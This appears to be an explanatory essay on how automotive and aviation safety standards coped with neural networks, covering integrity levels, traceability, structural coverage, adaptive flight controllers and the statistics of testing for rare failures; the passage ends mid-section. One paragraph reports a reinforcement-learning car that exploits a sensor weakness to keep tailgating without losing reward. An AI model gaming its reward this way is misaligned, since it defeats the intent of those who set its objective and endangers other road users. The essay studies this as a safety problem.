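# How safety engineers responded to machine learning in cars and aircraft, and what AI alignment research took from them

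## How was critical software judged safe before machine learning?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Software has run such systems for decades, and engineers have developed strict methods for deciding when to trust it, on the assumption that programmers wrote it to meet a specification. As neural networks improved after 2012, car and aircraft companies wanted to use software that learns its behaviour from data, and safety engineers had to decide how to respond. Some of their ideas later reached research on the safety of advanced AI.

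These engineers work under different rules in different industries. Functional-safety engineers deal with harm from malfunctioning electrical, electronic and software systems in plants and machinery, and automotive safety engineers do the same for cars. Avionics engineers, who build aircraft electronics, answer to public authorities, chiefly the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An authority must certify each new type of airliner, which means formally accepting that it meets the safety rules. Car makers have more freedom. In the United States they certify their own vehicles against federal standards, as Van Eikema Hommes (2016) explained in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the national road-safety regulator. Even where a new car model needs outside approval, its individual pieces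 of equipment are not certified separately, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a largely French industrial working group.

### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Engineers in all these fields begin by identifying what could go wrong. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting. No system has zero risk, and the tolerable level for a military aircraft differs from that for an airliner.

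The definition of a hazard in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, covers only harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from the design intent. Van Eikema Hommes objected that this definition could miss accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

Once engineers have identified the hazards, they assign an integrity level, a grade of required rigour that rises with the harm a failure could cause. Each field has its own scale.

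| Standard | What it governs | Grades, lowest to highest | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Programmable electronic safety systems across industry | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the system must reduce risk |
| ISO 26262 (2011) | Electrical and electronic systems in series-production passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes | QM (no special safety measures), then ASIL A to ASIL D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
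| DO-178C (2011) | Software in airborne systems | Level E to Level A | Severity of the failure's effect |

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 26262 was voluntary. DO-178C, for aircraft software, is narrower in scope. Its users receive their safety requirements from engineers working on the whole aircraft and must show that the software meets them. According to *What is DO-178C?*, a page from the software-tools company AdaCore, it appeared in December 2011 with modest changes to the core of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. The FAA recognised it in July 2013 as one acceptable way, but not the only one, to satisfy the regulations.

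### One braking function, from hazard to test

In one conventional form of automatic emergency braking, a radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a short program applies the brakes when the gap falls below a threshold that depends on speed. Two hazards are obvious before design begins. The car may fail to brake for an obstacle, or it may brake hard when nothing is ahead and be hit from behind.

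Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard on the severity of the injuries, the exposure (how common the driving situation is) and the controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm). A table turns the three grades into an ASIL. In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) applied the 2018 edition to a braking function. They ran standard test scenarios in a driving simulator with the function switched off and a simulated driver who never brakes. In one scenario, two cars travel at 50 km/h, 40 metres apart, and the car in front slows at 6 metres per second squared. The cars collide after 4.3 seconds with a speed difference of 44 km/h. The severity grade was the highest possible, but an attentive driver would have had time to react, so the controllability grade was mild and the result was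 ASIL B. With a gap of 12 metres, the driver had one second, and the result was ASIL D.

Sini and Violante excluded the 12-metre case as foreseeable misuse, since the driver had chosen to follow so closely, and assigned ASIL B to the goal that the system "brakes when there are obstacles". They did not analyse unintended braking. The B rating therefore applies to one safety goal, not the whole function, and depends on a judgement about which drivers to count. Van Eikema Hommes found a similar weakness in an example about radar cruise control on a tight motorway exit. The possible crash had the highest severity, but the exposure and controllability grades lowered the scenario's rating to QM, and it was unclear what evidence supported the controllability grade. Under the standard, however, engineers must keep the worst result across all scenarios, which limits the effect of any one optimistic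 grade.

Engineers then derive requirements from the safety goal, and these requirements inherit its grade. The work usually follows the V-model of development. Engineers work down the left side of the V from vehicle-level goals to system requirements, software requirements, design and code. Then they work up the right side, testing the small units of code, then the assembled software, then the vehicle, each against the corresponding level on the left.

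A software requirement for the braking function might be to command the brakes within a fixed time when the radar reports a valid gap below the threshold for the current speed and the driver is not overriding the system. A programmer can implement that in a few lines of code, and a reviewer can compare those lines with the requirement. The team also records traceability, the links from each piece of code back to a requirement and from each safety requirement back to a hazard. An assessor can follow these links to identify suspect code that has no requirement, as well as requirements that lack code or a test.

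How much of this the team has to do depends on the ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives an example from the software part of the standard. The standard recommends graceful degradation, which keeps a reduced function running after a fault, at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation about running independent copies in parallel at A or B, and highly recommends it only at D.

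Engineers check the tests themselves by measuring structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests have run. The weakest version requires every statement to run at least once, and a stronger one requires every decision to come out both true and false. For its most critical software, aviation uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking decision above has three conditions: the gap is short, the radar reading is valid, and the driver is not overriding. Four tests are enough to cover it. In one, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. In each of the other three, a different single condition fails and the car does not brake.

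Besides making testing thorough, MC/DC exposes gaps between the requirements and the code. John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, pointed out that engineers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. They can reach the required coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches. Measuring coverage also reveals any branch that no requirement leads to, because the tests never enter it.

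### Why the standards control the process

Aviation sets numerical limits on the probability of dangerous failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. The limits for the next two grades of severity, hazardous and major, are about one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand per flight hour.

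The billion comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from aircraft systems. That left a budget of one in ten million hours for all system-related catastrophes together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

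10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA has kept the values because service experience has been acceptable, but a calculation that meets them does not by itself prove compliance.

Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. DO-178C therefore holds that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified like that of a random hardware failure, and it gives no credit for software reliability models. Testing cannot supply the figure either. Rushby calculated in *Aircraft Software Certification* that demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 114,000 years of testing. Engineers also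 cannot test every case in a complex system, because they may be unable even to list all its states.

The standards control the work instead. Developers must plan it, write requirements, review them, trace them, test against them and keep records, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. DO-178B set 66 objectives for Level A software, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D, and people outside the development team had to carry out some of them. (A safety case, a written argument that a particular system is acceptably safe, was an alternative in some industries.)

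There is a puzzle here. The tolerable failure rate drops a hundredfold between Level B and Level A, but the list grows by a single objective. Why should more evidence that the code is correct mean that it fails less often? In a talk, Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, summed up the reasoning behind integrity levels as "we'll show how hard we've tried", and added that there was little evidence of what worked. His 2011 paper offers a more charitable account, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. On this view, good development evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, so

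P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

More work on correctness lowers the first factor. This explains the practice, but estimating that factor is still a matter of judgement.

The best argument for this approach is its safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He gave part of the credit to factors outside the standards: honest accident investigation, a small number of experienced companies, and designs that change slowly. The record has since become harder to interpret. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Code can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong, and Van Eikema Hommes reported that most software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, not coding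 errors. Airline flying is still very safe. The National Academies noted that, at the 2022 fatality rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### Components that learn

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour was set by training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a network can take an image as a grid of numbers and apply layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for "pedestrian". In 2012 a network called AlexNet classified images far more accurately than earlier methods, and interest in using such networks for driving and flying grew after that.

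In supervised learning, the most common method for such tasks, developers first collect examples with the right answers attached, such as street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Write the network as a function h with weights θ, and the examples as inputs xᵢ with correct answers uᵢ. Training then looks for weights that make the average error small:

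minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ loss(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ).

The developers choose the examples, the shape of the network, the measure of error (the loss) and the algorithm, but not the individual weights. In reinforcement learning, a different method, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training favours the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

Training may stop before the system enters service or continue afterwards. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes a network with frozen weights, which stays the same after development, from online learning, in which the weights keep changing in use. If the weights are frozen, the version that engineers test is the version that flies. With online learning, the network may change after testing, so the test results may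 no longer apply. The paper's proposal excludes online learning because of the complexity it adds. Delseny and colleagues also limited their work to systems that finish learning before service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers or users intend. Salay and colleagues described a small case of the problem in a car trained by reinforcement learning. The car loses reward for driving too close to others, so it learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors that lets it keep driving too close without losing reward. Salay and colleagues classed this as a fault in the reward function, which ISO 26262's existing procedures could accommodate. Alignment researchers study the same gap between the objective developers set and the result they wanted, including in systems that can act in too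 many ways for anyone to list the hazards in advance.

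## Why did trained models not fit the existing rules?

If the maker of the radar braking system adds a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians, so that the car brakes for them too, the hazards and safety goals hardly change. But nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, and an assessor cannot match the network's weights to requirements or judge the weights by reading them. Engineers in the car and aircraft industries described these problems in detail between about 2008 and 2020. They agreed that the existing standards fitted badly, but disagreed about how much of the standards still worked and whether the trouble came from neural networks or from the tasks companies gave them.

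### Functions without a complete specification

The objection about specifications is older than the widespread use of deep neural networks in cars. In 2012, the year after ISO 26262 appeared, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that the standard relied on complete specifications, which some driver assistance systems could not have. The team came from TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, and Bosch, a car-parts supplier. Machine learning was only one of the techniques they considered.

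A specification can be described as a mapping from a system's inputs to its outputs, f: I → O. Engineers derive this mapping from a safety goal using a model of the world outside the system. For anti-lock brakes, that model is the physics of the car, and it is complete enough for engineers to show that the design has no unsafe behaviour. A system that reacts to traffic needs assumptions about what the objects around it are and what other drivers will do, and some of those assumptions will sometimes be false.

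An oversimplified model of the world treats different situations as the same. Spanfelner and colleagues took their example from a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009. An airbag system recognised accidents by acceleration, and a pothole produced enough acceleration to set off the airbag, which led to an accident. The software did what its specification required, so there was no coding error.

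A model can also be underspecified, meaning that engineers have only samples of the right behaviour, such as thousands of hours of video with the objects labelled. They choose a general-purpose function and tune its parameters, by machine learning or another method, until it handles the samples well. Good results on the samples can be misleading. For example, a straight line may closely fit points taken from a sine curve, but no choice of parameters will turn the line into a sine curve.

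Engineers can study an oversimplified model before they build anything and estimate where it will go wrong. When they use labelled video instead, the mapping from input to output doesn't exist until they tune the parameters, after they have designed and written much of the software. This leaves a gap in the chain that should lead from safety goal to code. Tests at the lower levels of the V-model can show that the general-purpose function and the learning algorithm work as intended, but even testing every neuron before training would give no evidence that the trained network finds pedestrians.

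Spanfelner and colleagues thought better sensors would reduce these weaknesses but never remove them. Tuning an object recogniser to miss fewer real objects also makes it raise more false alarms. A radar that cannot measure height may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. Their extreme case was the dummy cars used in testing, which look real to the sensor but do no damage in a collision.

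Salay and colleagues took up this argument in 2017 and added a finding from psychology that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. If that is right, a programmer who wrote the detector by hand would also lack a complete specification. The gap comes from the task, and it is a large part of why companies turned to machine learning.

Trained models do fit the existing rules in part. Engineers can still require the system to "identify pedestrians" and trace that requirement back to a hazard. They can also write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggested a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would let the system discard some false detections.

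### A pedestrian detector in the V-model

At the top of the V, the team can work much as before. It can identify and grade the hazards, and write a system requirement that the car detect any pedestrian in its path early enough to stop.

The first obstacle is writing the software requirements. The radar requirement covered every combination of gap and speed in one sentence. An equivalent requirement for the camera would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the team supplies labelled images instead. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explained that these are a poor substitute because a training set covers only its own examples, whereas a specification can cover an unlimited set of inputs. The examples may not represent the road, and they may include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. Road conditions can also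 change over time until the data no longer matches them. Engineers can write requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of night-time images of children, and check the collection against them, but this does not establish how the trained model will behave.

Traceability fails at the design level. A network's design consists of layers and connections, and developers could use the same design to recognise road signs or cats. The behaviour depends on the weights. A modern network may have hundreds of millions of them, and developers can't trace any particular weight to a requirement. The assessor therefore loses the checks that traceability links made possible in the radar program. The team can still link the safety goal to the data requirements and the final tests, but not to the weights.

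Coding rules and code reviews still apply to the program that runs the network. That program mostly multiplies and adds, and a reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly. But if the network fails to detect people in dark coats, the cause is in the weights, and a reviewer would not find it by reading them.

Structural coverage gives a misleadingly good result. In a typical implementation, processing a single image runs almost every statement in the program, whether or not the network finds the pedestrian in the image. MC/DC adds little because the program contains few decisions. Engineers can therefore reach full coverage without learning which pedestrians the network misses.

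Engineers can still test the whole braking system and the whole car, since these tests only compare what the car does with what it should do. Engineers now have to rely on these tests for most of the evidence they used to gather at every level.

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much each obstacle matters. For each verification method (such as reviews and code analysis) and each testing method in the software part of ISO 26262, they asked whether it would still work without a specification, and whether it would still work on a component that people cannot interpret. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

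| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The methods that opacity rules out are therefore mostly reviews and analysis, while a missing specification also rules out about half the testing methods. A pedestrian-detecting network usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but their figures limit how many methods could still work. A method must work despite each problem separately to work despite both, so at most 26% of the verification methods remain. Among the testing methods, 48% fail for lack of a specification and 3% because of opacity, which leaves between 49% and 52%, depending on how many methods fail for both reasons.

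These figures also suggest that work on interpreting networks would be useful even without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. A reviewer who could follow a pedestrian detector's logic could therefore spot flaws in it without a written definition of a pedestrian.

### How much of the standards still applied

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, lists artificial intelligence in a table of software design techniques as a means of fault correction. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A team that wanted to use it at those higher levels would have to give its reasons and agree them with the assessor. The entry concerns software that reacts flexibly to faults in a running system, so read literally, it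 neither bans nor permits a network whose main function is to recognise pedestrians. It does show how little the standard's writers trusted such techniques where failures would be serious.

ISO 26262 did not address the particular features of machine learning. Salay and colleagues compared all ten parts of the standard with how developers build learned components, and found five areas where the standard needed to change.

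Salay and colleagues began with the definition of a hazard, which they wanted to include dangerous interactions between people and vehicles. For example, a driver who comes to trust an automated steering function may stop watching the road or gradually lose the skill needed to take over. This can happen without any malfunction, and calling it misuse is too simple because the automation itself changes how people drive.

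The next area was faults, some of which seem peculiar to neural networks but are ordinary software faults. For example, if a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, the cause is a fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network are new, however, and the paper recommended that the standard require tools designed to find them.

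Salay and colleagues proposed dividing functions by whether engineers can fully specify them. The standard could require conventional programming for functions that can be fully specified. For other functions, such as perception, they argued that it should relax its demand for completeness and instead use partial specifications, requirements on the training data, and measures of how well the data cover the possible situations.

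The fourth area was how much of the system developers hand over to learning. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of small components that assessors can understand one at a time. Even if researchers could identify parts of the network with distinct functions, retraining it on slightly different data might rearrange them arbitrarily. The approach can also need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should allow machine learning only inside individual components, but some developers of automated driving have since disregarded this.

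Finally, they assessed the 75 techniques that the standard prescribes for software. Of these, 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that programmers would still write the architecture, and sorted the unit-level techniques by how well each suited a learned component.

| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | Testing values at the boundaries of the input range | The tester does not need to know how the component works inside |
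| Applies directly | Fault injection | Engineers can break connections or change weights at random |
| Needs adapting | Walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together | People cannot follow a network's logic as they follow code |
| Does not apply | Ban on using one variable name for several purposes | A trained network has nothing that corresponds to it |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply at all, whether the count included every technique or only the recommended ones. The other 60% or so applied directly or could be adapted, but that figure overstates the fit. Most of the highly recommended techniques that applied directly were ones the standard emphasises at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake, and the techniques that needed adapting were of little use until someone adapted them.

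But some of the 40% mattered little for safety. Many of the techniques assume a language such as C, in which the program is a list of commands, so they would also exclude well-established languages of other kinds. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to help people understand the code and notice mistakes. A developer of a learned component could look for another way to make the component easier to understand.

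### Retraining and earlier evidence

Retraining creates a problem even for a small component. Many different settings of the weights may work about equally well, so a second training run on the same data may produce a network that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure. Changing the data can also change the result. Salay and colleagues concluded that this makes it hard to correct errors in a network or to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

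Engineers have to check each new version of conventional software for side effects, but they can usually limit the checks to what the change affects. Guidelines for developing aircraft systems call for an analysis of a modification's effects, and engineers can use traceability links to find the requirements and tests involved. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight at once, so engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same.

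The objection is strongest for evidence that depended on the old weights, such as an analysis of the network's internal structure or a record of safe service. It is weaker for tests, because a team that has kept its test images can run the new version on all of them, often automatically.

### What engineers in industry reported

Industry practitioners also had trouble applying the existing rules. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) draws on six workshops with industry partners, a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields, all from a Swedish project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The workshops used a camera system for detecting animals as their example. Participants could not say whether ISO 26262 should treat a deep neural network as a single software unit or as a larger component. They did not know what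 complete test coverage would mean for one, or which measure of accuracy belonged in its requirements. Some asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for the requirements, and low-level requirements that engineers could verify seemed to be among the hardest to write.

Of the 49 people who answered the survey in July and August 2017, 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and professional groups on LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The answers are therefore good evidence that safety engineers were uncertain, but weaker evidence that the problems had no solution.

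Most of the 64 papers in the literature review appeared in two waves. The first, between 2002 and 2007, had 29 papers, mostly on neural networks in flight controllers. The second, between 2013 and 2016, had 25, mostly on cars. Borg and colleagues matched the solutions in these papers to the problems they addressed. They found several that addressed opacity and the enormous number of possible inputs, but none that addressed how to specify requirements, the objection Spanfelner and colleagues had put first.

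Borg and colleagues were also less hopeful than Salay and colleagues about repairing ISO 26262. They expected that closing the gap would require new standards, not incremental updates. In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) still described the guidance on applying the standard to machine learning as minimal, but they found research that could help meet its requirements and discussed it for each major phase of the V-model.

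### Aircraft software that changes in flight

Aviation researchers had met the problem earlier and in a harder form. They wanted flight controllers that could adjust themselves after a wing was damaged or a control surface failed. Engineers already used a limited version, in which the computer selects settings from a table based on speed and altitude. They could test each entry before the aircraft flew. No table can hold an entry for every kind of damage, so researchers proposed controllers that would learn new settings in flight.

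*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, traced the difficulty to a basic premise of certification, that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. According to Borg and colleagues, the study treated the need for complete requirements as the hardest problem. It also found that developers might be unable to set pass marks for tests in advance, that AI software often came from open-source communities that had not documented its design, and that regulators expected a design they could understand.

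The FAA sponsored a second study, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell. It states the premise in almost the same way: engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. But its definition of an adaptive system also includes software that learns only during development, and one of its examples shows that a neural network need not violate the premise.

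The example was a fuel gauge. The shape of an aircraft's fuel tanks makes the relation between sensor readings and fuel quantity too complicated for a formula, so engineers usually use a large table of values generated from a detailed simulation of the fuel system. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates instead trained a neural network on data from the same kind of simulation. They checked it on separate data, showed mathematically that its output could not change sharply between the tested points, and froze the weights. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that, with the weights frozen and the mathematics thoroughly reviewed, using the network in flight raised much the same concerns as using a conventional gauge.

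The fuel gauge had a reference for the right answer, which a pedestrian detector lacks. Engineers could use the simulation to calculate the correct output for any state of the tanks. They could not trace individual weights to requirements by inspection, but Wilkinson and colleagues accepted a demonstration that the network's behaviour matched the specified behaviour. This supports the view that the missing specification is the more basic problem, because engineers with a complete reference can make up for some of a network's missing traceability by comparing its behaviour with that reference.

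The Honeywell team then considered a controller that keeps learning in flight, and checked which DO-178C objectives would become harder to meet. The controller's settings are real numbers that can take infinitely many values. The correct result of a test also depends on what the controller has learned by then, which engineers may not know. The table lists some of the team's findings.

| DO-178C objective | Added difficulty | Suggested response |
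|---|---|---|
| Develop high-level and low-level requirements | Engineers may lose guarantees of stability as they break the requirements into smaller ones | Reuse mathematical models of the whole system as software requirements |
| Show traceability between requirements and code | Links may not show that the requirements cover all behaviour, or that no unintended behaviour exists | Mathematical proof and automated analysis |
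| Test normal and abnormal inputs | Tests cannot cover every input in every learned state | More simulation and analysis, and a way to group similar learned states |
| Measure structural coverage | Covering the code does not show how many learned states the tests covered | A new measure, which did not yet exist |
| Produce the executable program | None | None needed |
| Keep software partitions separate | Possibly none | None given |

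The team lacked the resources to finish the exercise and could not reach a conclusion on some objectives. It mainly recommended doing more of the work before anyone writes software. Engineers would decide what the whole system must never do, limit the values the controller may learn, and specify how the aircraft detects a breach and falls back to a safe mode. DO-178C could then govern the software that enforces those limits.

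Many of the difficulties in the table disappear if the weights are frozen, because engineers then have only one learned state to examine. The studies of adaptive flight control therefore do not show that DO-178C was equally unsuitable for every neural network. However, frozen networks still have the problems with traceability and structural coverage, as the pedestrian detector shows.

An earlier, simpler comparison gave a milder result. In the NASA paper *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) grouped the guidelines of DO-178B into 25 topics and judged only six to be harder for adaptive software, including requirements definition, the verification plan and the test cases. The design and traceability document was not among the six, although the Honeywell team listed traceability as a difficulty. The judgements may differ because Jacklin asked whether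 developers could produce the document, while the Honeywell team asked whether the links in it would prove that the software had no unintended behaviour.

### Is a wrong output just an ordinary failure?

Some engineers doubted that learned components needed much special treatment, and Salay and colleagues held a version of this view. They argued that a flaw in the training data or the learning algorithm can only raise the component's error rate, so the result is always a wrong output for some input. Most failures of conventional software take the same form. Engineers can therefore use the failure analysis already in ISO 26262 to study what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian. They can also use any test that doesn't require looking inside the component.

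Jacklin reported that some aviation developers claimed existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. Jacklin agreed that a company could write all the required documents, but said DO-178B offered no measure of whether the requirements and tests in them were good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates to work with applicants had to judge their quality, and they had never certified an adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, so they had no approved example to compare a new one with.

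The argument about ordinary failures is convincing about their consequences, because a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether the cause is a neural network or a loose wire. It is less convincing about their frequency. The standards rely on rigorous work to leave few faults, but developers of a learned component have to assume that it will keep making mistakes. They can estimate the error rate from test data, but the estimate has statistical uncertainty, and the rate during a particular period of driving may differ from the long-run average. For functions with a high ASIL, Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could ever reduce the rate enough. They recommended additional protection, such as a second recogniser trained on different data, so that a disagreement between the two would signal a possible error.

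If errors are inevitable, engineers could set a numerical limit on them, as they do for hardware failures. Participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether the hardware targets in ISO 26262 could serve as that limit. The comparison is imperfect because a worn part usually fails in one car at a time, while every copy of a frozen network makes the same mistake on the same image. The network's failure rate therefore depends on how often cars on the road encounter images that it gets wrong.

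Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed a method of this kind in 2012. For a camera system, engineers would list the conditions that interfere with object recognition, estimate how often each combination occurs, and test the system on all but the rarest combinations. They would then multiply the rate of false detections by the chance that a false detection leads to a violation of the safety goal, and compare the result with an accepted limit. Each manufacturer would set its own limit until the industry agreed on a common one. Engineers would also continue to monitor the cars after sale. The method's weakness is that the combinations engineers leave out may each be rare but could together account for many of the situations a car encounters.

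## Could testing alone show that a learned system is safe enough?

Engineers who cannot check a network's weights against a specification can still run the system and count its failures. This works for frequent failures, but researchers had shown by 1993 that the tests would take far too long for the rare failures that safety targets address. Their argument was about ordinary software, and the argument's assumptions are harder to satisfy with learned components.

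### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

An assessor who wants to rule out a rate of r or worse, and accepts a 5% risk that luck will hide a bad system, needs a test long enough to bring this chance down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

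n ≥ ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system that fails at exactly the rate r would pass the test one time in 20. The chance that a system that passes is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a system meets it, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy. Rushby's figure of 114,000 years is for one billion hours, without the factor of three.

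In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the car is better takes much longer, because the test has to tell two low rates apart.

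| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size | 11 billion | 161 million |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a claim about the injury rate needs about one seventieth as many test miles as a claim about the death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths, developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing self-driving cars.

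### The argument in 1993

The reasoning came from aviation and other critical computing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years.

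Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

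The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that two fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as about 1% per hour. An experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Confirming that shared failures are as rare as aviation requires would take as long as testing the whole system. The same problem arises with a second pedestrian recogniser trained on different data. It may catch many of the first one's errors, but engineers cannot assume the two fail independently and multiply their error rates.

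Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which probabilities express how strongly an observer believes something and change as evidence arrives. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

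t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without failure. An observer who wants to be highly confident in the system after a test short enough to be practical must already have most of that confidence before the test begins.

A development method's past success gives only limited assurance about the next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method had met its target on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product would still have a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

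They suggested designing plants and vehicles so that no single program has to be so reliable. Draft guidelines for British nuclear plants took this approach and never assumed that critical software would do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, estimated that random testing can in practice demonstrate failure rates only down to around one in 1,000 demands. That may be enough for a backup that acts only in emergencies, but not for a controller that must work continuously.

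### What learning does to the assumptions

The rule of 3 ÷ r applies only if test conditions match later use. Rushby called for tests that reproduce the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs the system will receive in service. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

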